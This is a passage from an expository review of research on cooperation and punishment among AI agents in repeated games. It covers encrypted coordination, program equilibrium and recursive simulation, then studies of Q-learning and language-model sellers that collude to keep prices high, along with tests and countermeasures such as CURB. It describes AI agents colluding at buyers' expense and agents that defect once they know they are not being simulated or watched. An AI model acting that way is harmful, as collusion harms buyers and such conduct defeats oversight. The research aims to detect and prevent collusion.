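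Finding an equilibrium of a repeated game can still be hard when the threats are easy to compute. Borgs and colleagues take an arbitrary game and add a player called the kibitzer, who picks one of the other players and suggests a different action. If the suggestion would have raised that player's payoff, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have lowered it, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. There are no other payoffs. Everyone's minmax payoff is clearly 0, but the kibitzer can earn more than 0 unless the others are playing an equilibrium of the original game. Finding an equilibrium of the repeated game with the kibitzer is therefore as hard as finding one for the original game played once.

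This also limits learning algorithms. If these problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, no efficient general-purpose learning rule can always be a best reply to itself in repeated games with three or more players. However, *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) notes that computers can often find equilibria for such games quickly in practice, and that the problem becomes easy if the punishers can correlate their actions.

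Two agents can sometimes hold a third to a lower payoff by correlating their choices. Suppose agents A, B and C each pick one of two servers. C gets 0 if A and B pick the same server and C picks the other, and otherwise gets 1. If A and B toss separate coins, C averages 3/4, and no other independent choices by A and B can lower that average. If they share a secret coin toss, they always pick the same server and C averages only 1/2. If C learns the result of the toss in advance, it gets 1 every time.

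In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) use encryption to let the players punishing a deviator share a secret. They assume that players can run only efficient programs, even when they deviate, and can remember secrets from one round to the next. If secure public-key encryption exists, a computer can then efficiently find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of sufficiently patient players.

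1. The players repeat a fixed sequence of actions.
2. If one of them deviates, the others publish encryption keys through their moves, with some actions standing for 0 and others for 1. One punisher then chooses a random number and sends it to the other punishers in encrypted form, again through its moves.
3. The punishers use this number to generate the same apparently random sequence, which tells them how to punish in each round. The deviator sees all their moves but can't predict the next one.

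The second stage takes time, and the deviator may still be profiting during it. With two actions per player, spelling out a 2,048-bit key takes 2,048 rounds. Agents that can exchange encrypted messages directly could skip most of these rounds. The punishment in this version lasts forever, and carrying it out may hurt the punishers. Halpern and colleagues therefore also give a version with limited punishments and fresh keys, which meets a computational form of subgame perfection.

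Punishers may also coordinate without encryption if they remember more than the player they are punishing. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* shows that the amount of correlation they can achieve is at most proportional to the ratio of their memory to that player's.

The results of Littman and Stone, Borgs and colleagues, and Halpern and colleagues all concern games in which players see every action. Adding noise can't make the general problem easier, since perfect monitoring is a special case of imperfect monitoring. But the positive results may not hold with noise. If players kept separate, unreliable records, they might disagree about who had deviated or when to start exchanging keys, and in the first version one false alarm would start a permanent punishment.

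### Programs that read each other

Encryption protects the punishers only if the deviator can't read their memory. But agents whose code is open to inspection can cooperate in another way, even if they meet only once. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains and extends. Each player submits a program that receives the other players' source code as input and chooses an action.

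The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. In the backup game, two copies of CliqueBot store and get 2 each. A player that submits any other program faces deletion and gets at most 0, so submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that, regardless of how patient the players are, programs of this kind can support any payoffs that players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least its minmax payoff.

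Two builders can easily miss this equilibrium, because if one adds a comment or a blank line, the programs no longer match and both defect. FairBot avoids this by cooperating if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. But proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible in practice.

A program can instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. If both programs did this every time, each simulation would start another and neither would finish. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such bots always cooperate, and the chain of simulations ends after (1 − ε)/ε steps on average.

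In the backup game, a program that always deletes earns 3ε against this bot, while one that cooperates earns 2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3, so the bot must simulate at least a third of the time. This matches the condition δ ≥ 1/3 for grim trigger, with the chance of a simulation in place of the discount factor.

Errors accumulate along the chain, much as they do between tit-for-tat agents. Suppose each simulation returns the wrong action 1% of the time. With ε = 0.01, the chain averages 99 simulations and the bots cooperate 67% of the time. With ε = 0.5, it averages one simulation and they cooperate 99% of the time.

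With three players, a bot that simulates both opponents starts up to two new simulations at every step, so the process may never end. If it simulates only one opponent and sees it defect, it can't tell whether that opponent was cheating or punishing the third player. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how deep the simulations go. Each program can then simulate all the others and read a complete history, and a folk theorem holds for any number of players. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, but a folk theorem still holds if each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's action. The backup game meets this condition because storing a copy always lowers one agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

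### Recursive joint simulation

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the agents watch one simulation together. Suppose a trusted computer holds both agents' code for a single round of the backup game.

1. With probability 1 − δ, the computer asks both agents to act immediately. With probability δ, it first simulates the whole situation, including itself and the chance of further simulations inside the first.
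2. Both agents see what their simulated copies did at every level, and then choose.
3. Only the choices of the real agents affect the payoffs.

A single simulation with no nested simulations wouldn't help, because agents that had seen it would know they were real and that nobody would see their choice before acting, so they would delete. In the recursive version, the simulated agents also see simulations, so no agent can tell whether it is real. An agent that deletes gains 1 if it is real, but if it is simulated, its deletion appears on the screen and can trigger a punishment in the real round.

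The deepest simulation finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and the real interaction corresponds to the last. The chance that exactly k simulations come before the real interaction is (1 − δ)δᵏ. An average discounted payoff gives the same weight to the round that follows k earlier ones. Any combination of strategies therefore yields the same expected payoffs as in an infinitely repeated game with discount factor δ, and the folk theorems carry over for any number of players. Grim trigger again needs δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 1/3, the computer runs only half a simulation on average.

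Kovarik and colleagues assume that the agents see the simulated actions correctly. But the equivalence depends only on how likely each round is to be the last, so it still holds if the screen shows only the usual noisy alarm for each simulation. At δ = 0.99, agents using grim trigger would then store in the real round only 17% of the time. A designer may have little control over δ in an ordinary relationship, but here the designer can choose a lower one. At δ = 0.4, grim trigger gives 1.935, close to the ceiling of 1.944 for punishments that hurt both agents.

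If the number of simulations has a known limit, an agent that sees the maximum number knows it is not a simulation, and cooperation collapses as it does in a repeated game with a known last round. Unfair outcomes also carry over from repeated games. For example, an agent may have to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to use the device only if all of them gain from it, because each would have to agree to take part.

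The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Suppose each agent independently recognises the real round with probability h and never mistakes a simulation for it. An agent that knows the round is real will delete, because nobody can punish it later. The agents can still cooperate when they aren't sure, so under grim trigger their average payoff falls from 2 to 2(1 − h), which is a 10% loss if they recognise the real round 10% of the time.

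Some tasks are harder to simulate convincingly than others. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, two donors each submit a program to a trusted third party. Each program receives only the amounts from the nested simulations and returns an amount to donate, so nothing in its input reveals whether the run is real. If the programs instead had to pay through their owners' bank accounts, the third party would need to build indistinguishable copies of the banks' systems.

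### Errors in reading code

An agent may misjudge a program even when it can inspect the code. In Block and Levine's work on codes of conduct, players receive a noisy signal of the strategy their opponent has chosen and also observe its play imperfectly.

These two kinds of evidence can be enough together when neither is enough alone. Suppose each agent in the backup game inspects its partner's code before they start, and deletes in every round if it rejects the code. The inspection wrongly rejects the agreed program 5% of the time and rejects any other program with probability b. If the agents meet only once, the agreed program averages 1.9, while one that always deletes averages 3(1 − b). For the agreed program to do at least as well, the inspection must reject other programs at least 37% of the time.

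When the agents meet repeatedly with δ = 0.25 and share the usual alarm, grim trigger alone can't sustain cooperation, because it requires a δ of at least 0.364. If the agents also inspect each other's code first, cooperation is an equilibrium as long as the inspection catches at least 19% of other programs. Each agent then gets an average payoff of 1.85.

For patient agents, an inspection this unreliable does more harm than good. The alarm alone can support an average of 1.944 at δ = 0.99, whereas false rejections would spoil almost a tenth of relationships from the start. Accurate inspection is much more valuable because it can distinguish a fault from a deliberate deletion, so agents that can rely on it don't have to punish each other for accidents. If a disk fails, the log shows only that the copy is missing, but the code shows that the agent tried to store it.

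### Whether the inspected code is the code that runs

An operator could publish the agreed program and secretly run another. The inspection would reject the published code only 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest agent, so agents that met only once couldn't cooperate. Suppose the inspection catches 95% of other programs when it sees the code that actually runs. A separate check would have to reveal that code in at least 35% of substitutions to raise the rejection rate to the 37% needed for cooperation in a single meeting.

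One solution is for a third party, rather than the operators, to run both programs, as in the donation example. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, achieve something similar without a single trusted party. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptographic tools might also let agents run a joint simulation themselves, so that nobody learns anything if one of them departs from the procedure.

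With language models, it is harder to say what the code is. As Kovarik and colleagues note, a model's output depends on its architecture, weights, prompt and sampling settings, so publishing the prompt reveals only part of the program. If a company hosts the model and updates the weights, the agent's behaviour can change while the prompt stays the same. An agent that fetches instructions from its operator can also change after it passes inspection. Its partners then have to inspect it again after each change or monitor what it does.

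## What reinforcement-learning agents learn about punishment

A reinforcement-learning agent learns its rule from the payoffs it receives in training. Because nobody writes the rule, researchers may disagree about what it does even when they can read every entry in the agent's memory. Two trained agents may cooperate without having learned to punish deviations, even though the folk theorems rely on such punishment.

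Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets in which two programs act as rival sellers and cooperate by keeping prices high. This cooperation harms buyers, so researchers usually want to know how to prevent it.

### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning a situation it can distinguish, and a column for each action. Each entry estimates the total discounted payoff from taking that action in that state and choosing as well as possible afterwards. In the backup game, an agent that remembers only the last round needs two columns and four rows, one for each combination of moves.

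After each round, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × highest estimate in the next row).

The learning rate α is the weight the agent gives to its latest experience. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.9 and both agents deleted their copies in the last round. In this round both store, and each gets a payoff of 2. If an agent's estimate for storing after mutual deletion was 10, and the highest estimate in the row for mutual storage is 12, the new estimate is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (2 + 0.9 × 12), or 10.42.

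During training, the agent explores by choosing actions at random, almost always at first and hardly ever later. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. Its estimate for an action in a given state changes only when it takes that action in that state, so a wrong estimate stays wrong once the agent stops trying the action. When two agents learn together, each keeps changing the other's environment, so the usual guarantee that a single Q-learner will find the best strategy doesn't apply.

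### Collusion when agents see only a noisy price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, trained pairs of Q-learners in a market adapted from Green and Porter's. Each learner acts as a firm and chooses one of 15 outputs between 70 and 105 units. The price equals the level of demand minus the firms' total output, and demand is randomly either 290 or 310 in each round. Firms that met only once would each produce 100 units and earn 10,000 on average. In a perfect cartel, each firm would produce 75 units and earn 11,250 on average. The cartel would raise the average price from 100 to 150. Buyers would lose 8,750 a round, while the two firms together would gain 2,500.

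Before choosing its output, each agent sees only the last round's price. If both agents produce 75 units and demand is high, the price is 160. A price of 140 could mean that demand has fallen or that the rival has raised its output to 95. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95 and ran 1,000 training sessions, each of which ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

The study measured what share of a perfect cartel's extra profit the agents obtained. For comparison, it also trained agents that saw both firms' outputs, and agents in a market with constant demand.

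| What agents see | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | 84.16% | 79.72% |
| Only the price | 89.60% | 76.25% |

When demand was random, agents that saw only the price did just 3.5 percentage points worse than agents that saw both outputs. This gap understates the effect of imperfect monitoring, because agents that see only the price have smaller tables (555 entries instead of 3,375) and so try each entry more often. To allow for this, Calvano and colleagues compared how much random demand lowered each group's result. The drop was 13.35 points for agents that saw only the price and 4.44 points for the others, so they attribute the 8.91-point difference to imperfect monitoring.

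Imperfect monitoring had a larger effect when shocks were larger. With five demand levels between 250 and 350, agents that saw only the price still obtained 71.93% of the extra profit, but by the same calculation the effect was nearly 18 points. Even fully rational firms couldn't collude perfectly in such a market.

These percentages make the rise in price look larger than it is. If output were steady, firms earning 76% of the extra profit would each produce about 87 units, and the average price would be about 126, roughly halfway between the competitive and cartel prices.

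Learning was also slow. With these settings, an agent still chooses at random 14% of the time after 500,000 rounds. That many rounds would take nearly 1,400 years at one decision per day, but about six days at one per second.

### A punishment that fades

Firms in Green and Porter's model count the rounds of a price war, but these agents can't, because they remember only one price. Suppose each agent produced 80 units after a high price and 100 after a low one. Their first price war would never end, because 100 units from each agent would keep the price low.

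The agents instead learned, on average, to produce a little more the lower the last price was. Suppose each agent raises its output by 0.4 units for every unit the price falls below its usual level. If one agent produces 10 units too many, the price falls by 10. Both then produce 4 extra units, which leaves the price 8 below normal, and the shortfall shrinks by a fifth in each later round. The price war fades without either agent counting rounds, because their extra output shrinks with the shortfall.

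Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to overproduce for a round. The other agent then raised its output, and both gradually returned to their earlier behaviour. The agents also punished each other after a fall in demand, as theory requires.

### Does the retaliation deter deviations?

The same researchers had earlier trained pairs of Q-learners to set prices that both could see, and had found a similar fall and recovery after a forced price cut, which they interpreted as a scheme of reward and punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this perfect-monitoring experiment with 1,024 pairs, then switched off learning and tested the learned strategies. On a collusion index that is 0 at the one-off equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price, the trained pairs averaged 0.67.

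The original pattern persisted. When one agent was forced to undercut the other for a round, its rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both agents returned to their earlier prices or price cycle. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, with later losses averaging about six times the immediate gain.

Other tests gave less support to the idea that the agents had learned to punish. When the researchers forced an agent to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs. They also paired each trained agent with a program that played grim trigger and began at a cooperative price. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents undercut this program, and they never regained its cooperation. In 914 pairs, play led to the same price or cycle from all 225 starting points, so these pairs would have recovered from any other disturbance as they did from a price cut.

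None of these results is decisive, because a genuine punishment strategy can produce the same behavior. For example, agents that play win-stay lose-shift react the same way whichever of them defected and always return to cooperation, yet they can be in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The grim-trigger test also puts agents that can no longer learn at a disadvantage, because they cannot discover that their new opponent will never cooperate again after a defection.

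Lopes de Moraes and De Losso provide the strongest evidence against deterrence. They calculated each agent's most profitable strategy, holding its partner's strategy fixed, and found that switching to it would raise discounted profit by 17.5% on average. That gain is large, given that moving from the one-off equilibrium to the monopoly price would raise profit by about 51%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing their best response, and only one pair had two such agents.

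A one-round price cut can lose money even when a longer deviation would be profitable. Ali's test for subgame perfection covers departures after every history, but the forced price cut tests a departure only from the usual prices. After the cut, the agent goes back to following its own table. It rarely encountered the resulting prices in training, so it responds to them poorly. An agent that also planned its later moves could profit from the same cut.

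Longer training may narrow this gap. The main experiment stopped after two million rounds, whereas the original one continued until the strategies were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment, and the best deviation then gained 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but strategies that allow a gain of that size are still far from an equilibrium.

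### The case for genuine collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept in *Algorithmic collusion* that reinforcement-learning agents sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design. They call this spurious collusion, and call collusion genuine only when rewards and punishments sustain the high prices. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that agents that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

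Their evidence includes retaliation after a forced price cut and how collusion changes with the discount factor. In the original price-setting experiment, about half the sessions also reached an equilibrium along the usual path of play, and the average loss from not responding optimally there was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute these figures, but they think the original test considered one change at a time along the usual path, whereas theirs allowed an agent to leave the path and keep deviating.

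The evidence supports a limited form of deterrence. A learning agent tries new prices mostly through isolated random moves, most of which lose money once the partner has reacted. The learned strategies can therefore discourage the deviations that agents are likely to encounter in training, but they wouldn't deter a rival that could study them and plan several moves ahead.

Spurious collusion does not require deterrence. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, study algorithms that operate batteries and show that apparent collusion can come from too little exploration. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learners can settle on a high price because they never discover that undercutting it would pay. If the estimated value of every price starts at zero and the agents happen to charge only the high price while they experiment, its estimate rises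 and the others stay at zero. Agents can settle on the competitive price in the same way. Chica and colleagues also identify Q-tables that make agents play grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if they are patient enough, so learning can end in either spurious collusion or collusion sustained by the threat of punishment.

The 2026 audit covers only agents that see both prices, so it doesn't settle what agents learn from a noisy price. For the Green–Porter market, Calvano and colleagues report forced deviations but not an agent's best response. The best response would be easy to calculate, because a trained partner's output depends only on the last price. The problem has 37 states, compared with 225 in the audit.

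The result could be different under noise. Random demand keeps pushing the price down after the agents stop experimenting, so they get more practice responding to low prices. They also seem to distinguish high prices from low ones, since on average they produce more after a low price than after a high one. But an average over 1,000 sessions can look smooth even if each agent's strategy is erratic, as the strategies in the audit were. The audit is also weak evidence about neural networks, or about language models that set prices, because it tested only agents that use tables.

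### Patience, payoffs and the strategies agents learn

Researchers can identify a learned strategy more easily in a prisoner's dilemma, where each agent has only two actions. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained Q-learners in 12 versions of the game, all with perfect monitoring. The versions combined a mutual cooperation payoff of 32, 40 or 48 with a δ of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. In every version, each player got 25 from mutual defection, and a lone defector got 50 while its partner got 12.

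| Payoff from mutual cooperation | δ needed for grim trigger to be an equilibrium | δ needed for grim trigger to be risk dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

As theory predicts, the agents cooperated more on average when they were more patient or cooperation had a higher payoff, and they never cooperated when grim trigger couldn't be an equilibrium. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) similarly finds that cooperative strategies become more common among Q-learners the further a game is beyond the threshold at which grim trigger becomes an equilibrium.

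The agents often failed to cooperate even above that threshold. With a cooperation payoff of 40 and δ = 0.75, grim trigger is both an equilibrium and risk dominant, but the agents cooperated less than 3% of the time, compared with about 60% for people playing the same game in the laboratory. Cooperation therefore depends on the learning process as well as the incentives. Garrido-Merchán's warning that experiments may only rediscover the threshold applies less here, because the agents kept defecting well above it.

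In a later version of the paper, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that when the algorithms used the standard training settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. Algorithms with more exploration cooperated more than people when both patience and the reward for cooperation were very high.

Agents that kept the same partner throughout training rarely learned grim trigger. Some learned tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift, and others learned to cooperate only after both players had defected. Two agents with this last rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This is never an equilibrium, because an agent could get a payoff of 50 by defecting when its partner cooperates.

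Kasberger and colleagues explain how agents can learn to cooperate after mutual defection. Two agents that always defect each get a payoff of 25 every round, and their estimated value of defecting after mutual defection may fall below their initial estimate for cooperating. If both switch to cooperating in that state at about the same time, they receive the higher payoff from mutual cooperation, which raises their estimate for cooperating further. Once exploration has ended, neither agent discovers that defecting in that state would give it a higher payoff.

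More exploration helped agents learn a strategy that punishes deviations. In the standard setting, agents randomly tried each entry about 20 times. When they tried each about 100 times, win-stay lose-shift became the most common strategy among agents with one round of memory in the four versions with high patience and a cooperation payoff of at least 40. With a cooperation payoff of 40, this strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least 2/3, so it is an equilibrium in all four versions.

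These agents had only eight entries in their tables, so they could explore them thoroughly. In the pricing audit, agents had 3,375 entries and barely tested many of them. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 200 without lengthening training, the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Too little experience with a large table can apparently weaken collusion and leave profitable deviations undiscovered.

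More exploration sometimes reduced cooperation. With δ = 0.9 and a cooperation payoff of 40, cooperation among agents with one round of memory fell from about 40% to about 20% when the number of random tries per entry rose from 20 to 1,000.

*Self-Play q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand et al., 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, Q-learners can learn win-stay lose-shift instead of permanent defection. Chica and colleagues point out that the proof assumes both players share one Q-table and relies on high initial estimates. Two separately trained agents may therefore not reach the same result.

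A high rate of cooperation doesn't prove that agents punish defection. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) shows that agents with no memory, which can't punish anyone, may learn to cooperate or to defect, depending on the learning rate and the payoffs. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023) reports that randomness in learning also doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80%. This randomness affects how agents update their estimates, whereas a false alarm misleads them about what a partner did.

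### What happens when partners change

Agents that cooperate with their training partner may not cooperate with other agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly paired agents from different training runs, with learning switched off, and the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, because they had learned different reactions to other prices.

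This doesn't prove that the original pairs lacked punishments. As with programs from different builders, each agent may have learned a strategy that forms an equilibrium with its original partner's strategy but not with its new partner's. But it shows that a developer can't judge how readily an agent will cooperate from its performance with the partner it trained with.

In the original price-setting experiment, the agents kept learning after they were given new partners. Their share of the extra cartel profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. Changing a seller's rivals may therefore lower prices only temporarily if the seller's agent keeps learning.

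When Kasberger and colleagues rematched agents within larger groups during training, grim trigger became common, and the rule of cooperating only after mutual defection disappeared. A regulator that rotated partners to break up collusion might instead train agents to use punishments that work against strangers. This result comes from a two-action game, so it may not hold in markets with many possible prices.

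### Making collusion harder to learn

Calvano and colleagues raise the possibility that withholding information about rivals' prices or outputs could prevent collusion. Their results suggest that the effect would be limited, since agents that saw only a noisy price kept about three quarters of the extra cartel profit. This doesn't contradict Sannikov and Skrzypacz, who found that collusion becomes impossible when rational firms react very quickly to a continuously fluctuating price, because demand in the experiment took only a few values and the researchers didn't vary the length of a round.

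In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) instead change how the agents learn. Their method, CURB, reduces an agent's reward if the agent behaves differently after a rival defects than after the rival cooperates. For example, suppose an agent can charge a high or a low price, and it chooses the low one 80% of the time after its rival defects and 10% of the time after its rival cooperates. The difference is 0.7, so with a penalty rate of 0.5 the agent loses 0.35 in every round, where 1 is a seller's monopoly profit. CURB also adds invented experiences to training, in which the agent undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't retaliate.

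In a price game with two sellers, CURB reduced the agents' share of the extra cartel profit from 88% to less than 1%. In a market where firms choose quantities, the strongest penalty brought the share to about zero, while blurred monitoring removed only part of it. The second comparison is rough because the demand levels were 290 and 310 under blurred monitoring but a constant 200 in the other conditions, and each condition had only 20 training runs.

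CURB is meant to remove the threat of retaliation, which Sivachandran and Paleja assume keeps prices high. Their tests of its separate parts don't clearly support that assumption. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, although it should have been enough if retaliation were the sole cause. If the agents had simply never tried undercutting, the invented experiences alone should have helped, but they made little difference, possibly because five for every hundred rounds were too few to outweigh the retaliation that agents actually experienced.

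Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that, with two players, a large enough penalty rules out any equilibrium of the retaliatory type they consider in which agents carry out punishments. In the price game, the theorem requires a penalty rate of at least about 1, but the experiments used rates of 0.5 or less. The proof does not rule out agents continuing to charge high prices without any threat of punishment, which is why CURB needs the invented experiences.

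Sellers have little reason to adopt a method that lowers their profits, so a regulator would probably have to require it. The same penalty would do harm in the backup game, where cooperation benefits both agents and hurts nobody else. It would discourage tit-for-tat and every other strategy that makes one agent's storage depend on the other's. Sivachandran and Paleja let the designer choose which actions count as defection, so the penalty can target only coordination that hurts others.

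## How language-model agents play repeated games under noise

Language-model agents usually enter a repeated game without having trained on it, and choose their moves based on a written prompt and a record of earlier rounds. If they pursue their own payoffs, the theory predicts that they will cooperate more when future payoffs matter more, punish deviations, and make those punishments temporary when signals are noisy. But agents with poor evidence may need to react more strongly to each bad signal, so an experimenter can't judge them simply by whether they forgive more as errors become more common.

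### The weight of the future

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared single and repeated play in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), and told each model to maximise its own points. The newer models almost always defected when they played only once. The prospect of further rounds raised the average payoff from 0.07 in single games to 0.59 in games that continued after each round with probability 0.8, on a scale where universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1.

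In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the language-model agents' cooperation hardly changed when the continuation probability δ was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This is a weak test of the theory, because all three values are above the thresholds at which grim trigger becomes an equilibrium (δ = 1/2) and risk dominant (δ = 2/3) with these payoffs. Comparing values on either side of 1/2 would be a sharper test. In the gossip experiments, which did cross the equilibrium threshold, two of the eight models switched from almost no cooperation to frequent cooperation, as predicted.

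One result in *CoopEval* contradicts the prediction more directly. When the models met a new partner each round and could see its recent record, they scored only 0.32 on average, and they cooperated more when the continuation probability was lower. Their average score fell to 0.23 when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly.

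*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites two earlier studies of how models respond to the continuation probability. In the first version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates almost regardless of the continuation probability or the reward for cooperating. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 didn't respond to the continuation probability either.

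Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Each player got 30 for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 37 and its partner 0. Each game continued after every round with probability 0.80, above the 0.35 at which grim trigger becomes an equilibrium and the 0.65 at which it becomes risk dominant. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games and rarely defected first. Without chat, people cooperated with it in 49% of rounds. A single exchange of messages before play raised this to 84%. Because the continuation probability never changed, the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would have defected in games that were likely to end sooner.

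A known final round is a harder test of cooperation because nobody can punish a defection in it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. In ten-round cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and 57% of the time in the last. People in similar experiments typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine, and dropped to zero in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

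Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour is closest to the theory, in which selfish players may cooperate until shortly before a known last round if some partners might reward cooperation. Some opponents here did play tit-for-tat. The threat of punishment can't explain Claude's cooperation in the last round, so Claude might also cooperate in relationships too short for the folk theorem to apply. GPT-5 Nano would probably defect in relationships of any length.

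### Responses to a forced deviation

As the dispute over Q-learners showed, high prices don't prove that agents punish price cuts. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period. They compare the rival's next price with its price in the original market. Both versions use the same random draws wherever the software allows it, so any systematic difference comes from the forced cut.

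A response of 1 means that the rival lowered its price by as much as the deviator did. Even a rival that cared only about current profit would respond by 0.29 to 0.44, because the deviator's lower price takes some of its customers. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it exceeds this baseline and the cut is unprofitable for the deviator. They forced cuts of either 10% or whatever size maximised the deviator's current profit. The last column of the table is for the second kind.

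| Pricing agent | Rival's response | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | 1.72 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.01 | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.23 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheater | 1.00 | No, in seven of nine runs |

Of the nine pricing agents that acted on a prompt alone, without instructions to punish, only GPT-5.2 punished. A version told to consider only current profit didn't respond the same way, which suggests that GPT-5.2 was taking future profit into account. Despite these punishments, only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level.

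The agents' notes predicted their behaviour poorly. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated.

The last two rows of the table describe small models that Tran and Yu trained by reinforcement learning. Against a rival that copied its last price, Qwen3-0.6B learned to keep its price high but never to punish. The other rival cut its price by 10 to 25% in about half of all periods unless a price war stopped it, and the model learned to match each cut.

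Tran and Yu paired each of two trained models with a copy of itself. Both pairs earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, and prices alone wouldn't have distinguished them. A forced price cut of 10% was profitable against the first model in every training run, but lost money against the second in four of nine runs. Even there the deterrence was weak, because cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

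No language model learned to wage the price war that would have stopped the cheating rival, although a war early in an episode would have earned more than matching. In each run, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses, too rarely to learn from it. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war, the model learned to wage one, but mostly in situations like those where they had forced it. The models therefore failed to learn for much the same reason as Q-learners that explore too little.

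Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied undercutting that arose by itself in markets with four sellers. The sellers were the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning set to a minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Lee tested 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The table shows how often a model lowered its price in the period after a rival first undercut it by at least a cent. The last column gives the share of the extra monopoly profit that markets with only that model achieved.

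| Model | Price cuts after undercutting, periods 2–30 | Price cuts after undercutting, periods 31–200 | Share of extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 54% | 18% | 79% |
| Gemini | 51% | 22% | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% | 24% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% | −15% |

In the later periods, the two models that retaliated least earned the most in markets where every seller was the same model. If threats of retaliation had kept prices high, one would expect the reverse. A seller could have raised its profit for one period from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price from the monopoly level of 2.05 to 1.50. Prices apparently stayed high because the agents seldom tried cuts that large. GPT's figure was negative because its prices usually drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because it competed hard.

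In mixed markets, weak retaliation reduced the profits of the model that kept prices up. Gemini opened at the highest price and settled highest, but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Lee's figures measure deterrence less directly than a forced price cut does, because many of the undercuts may have been too small to be worth answering.

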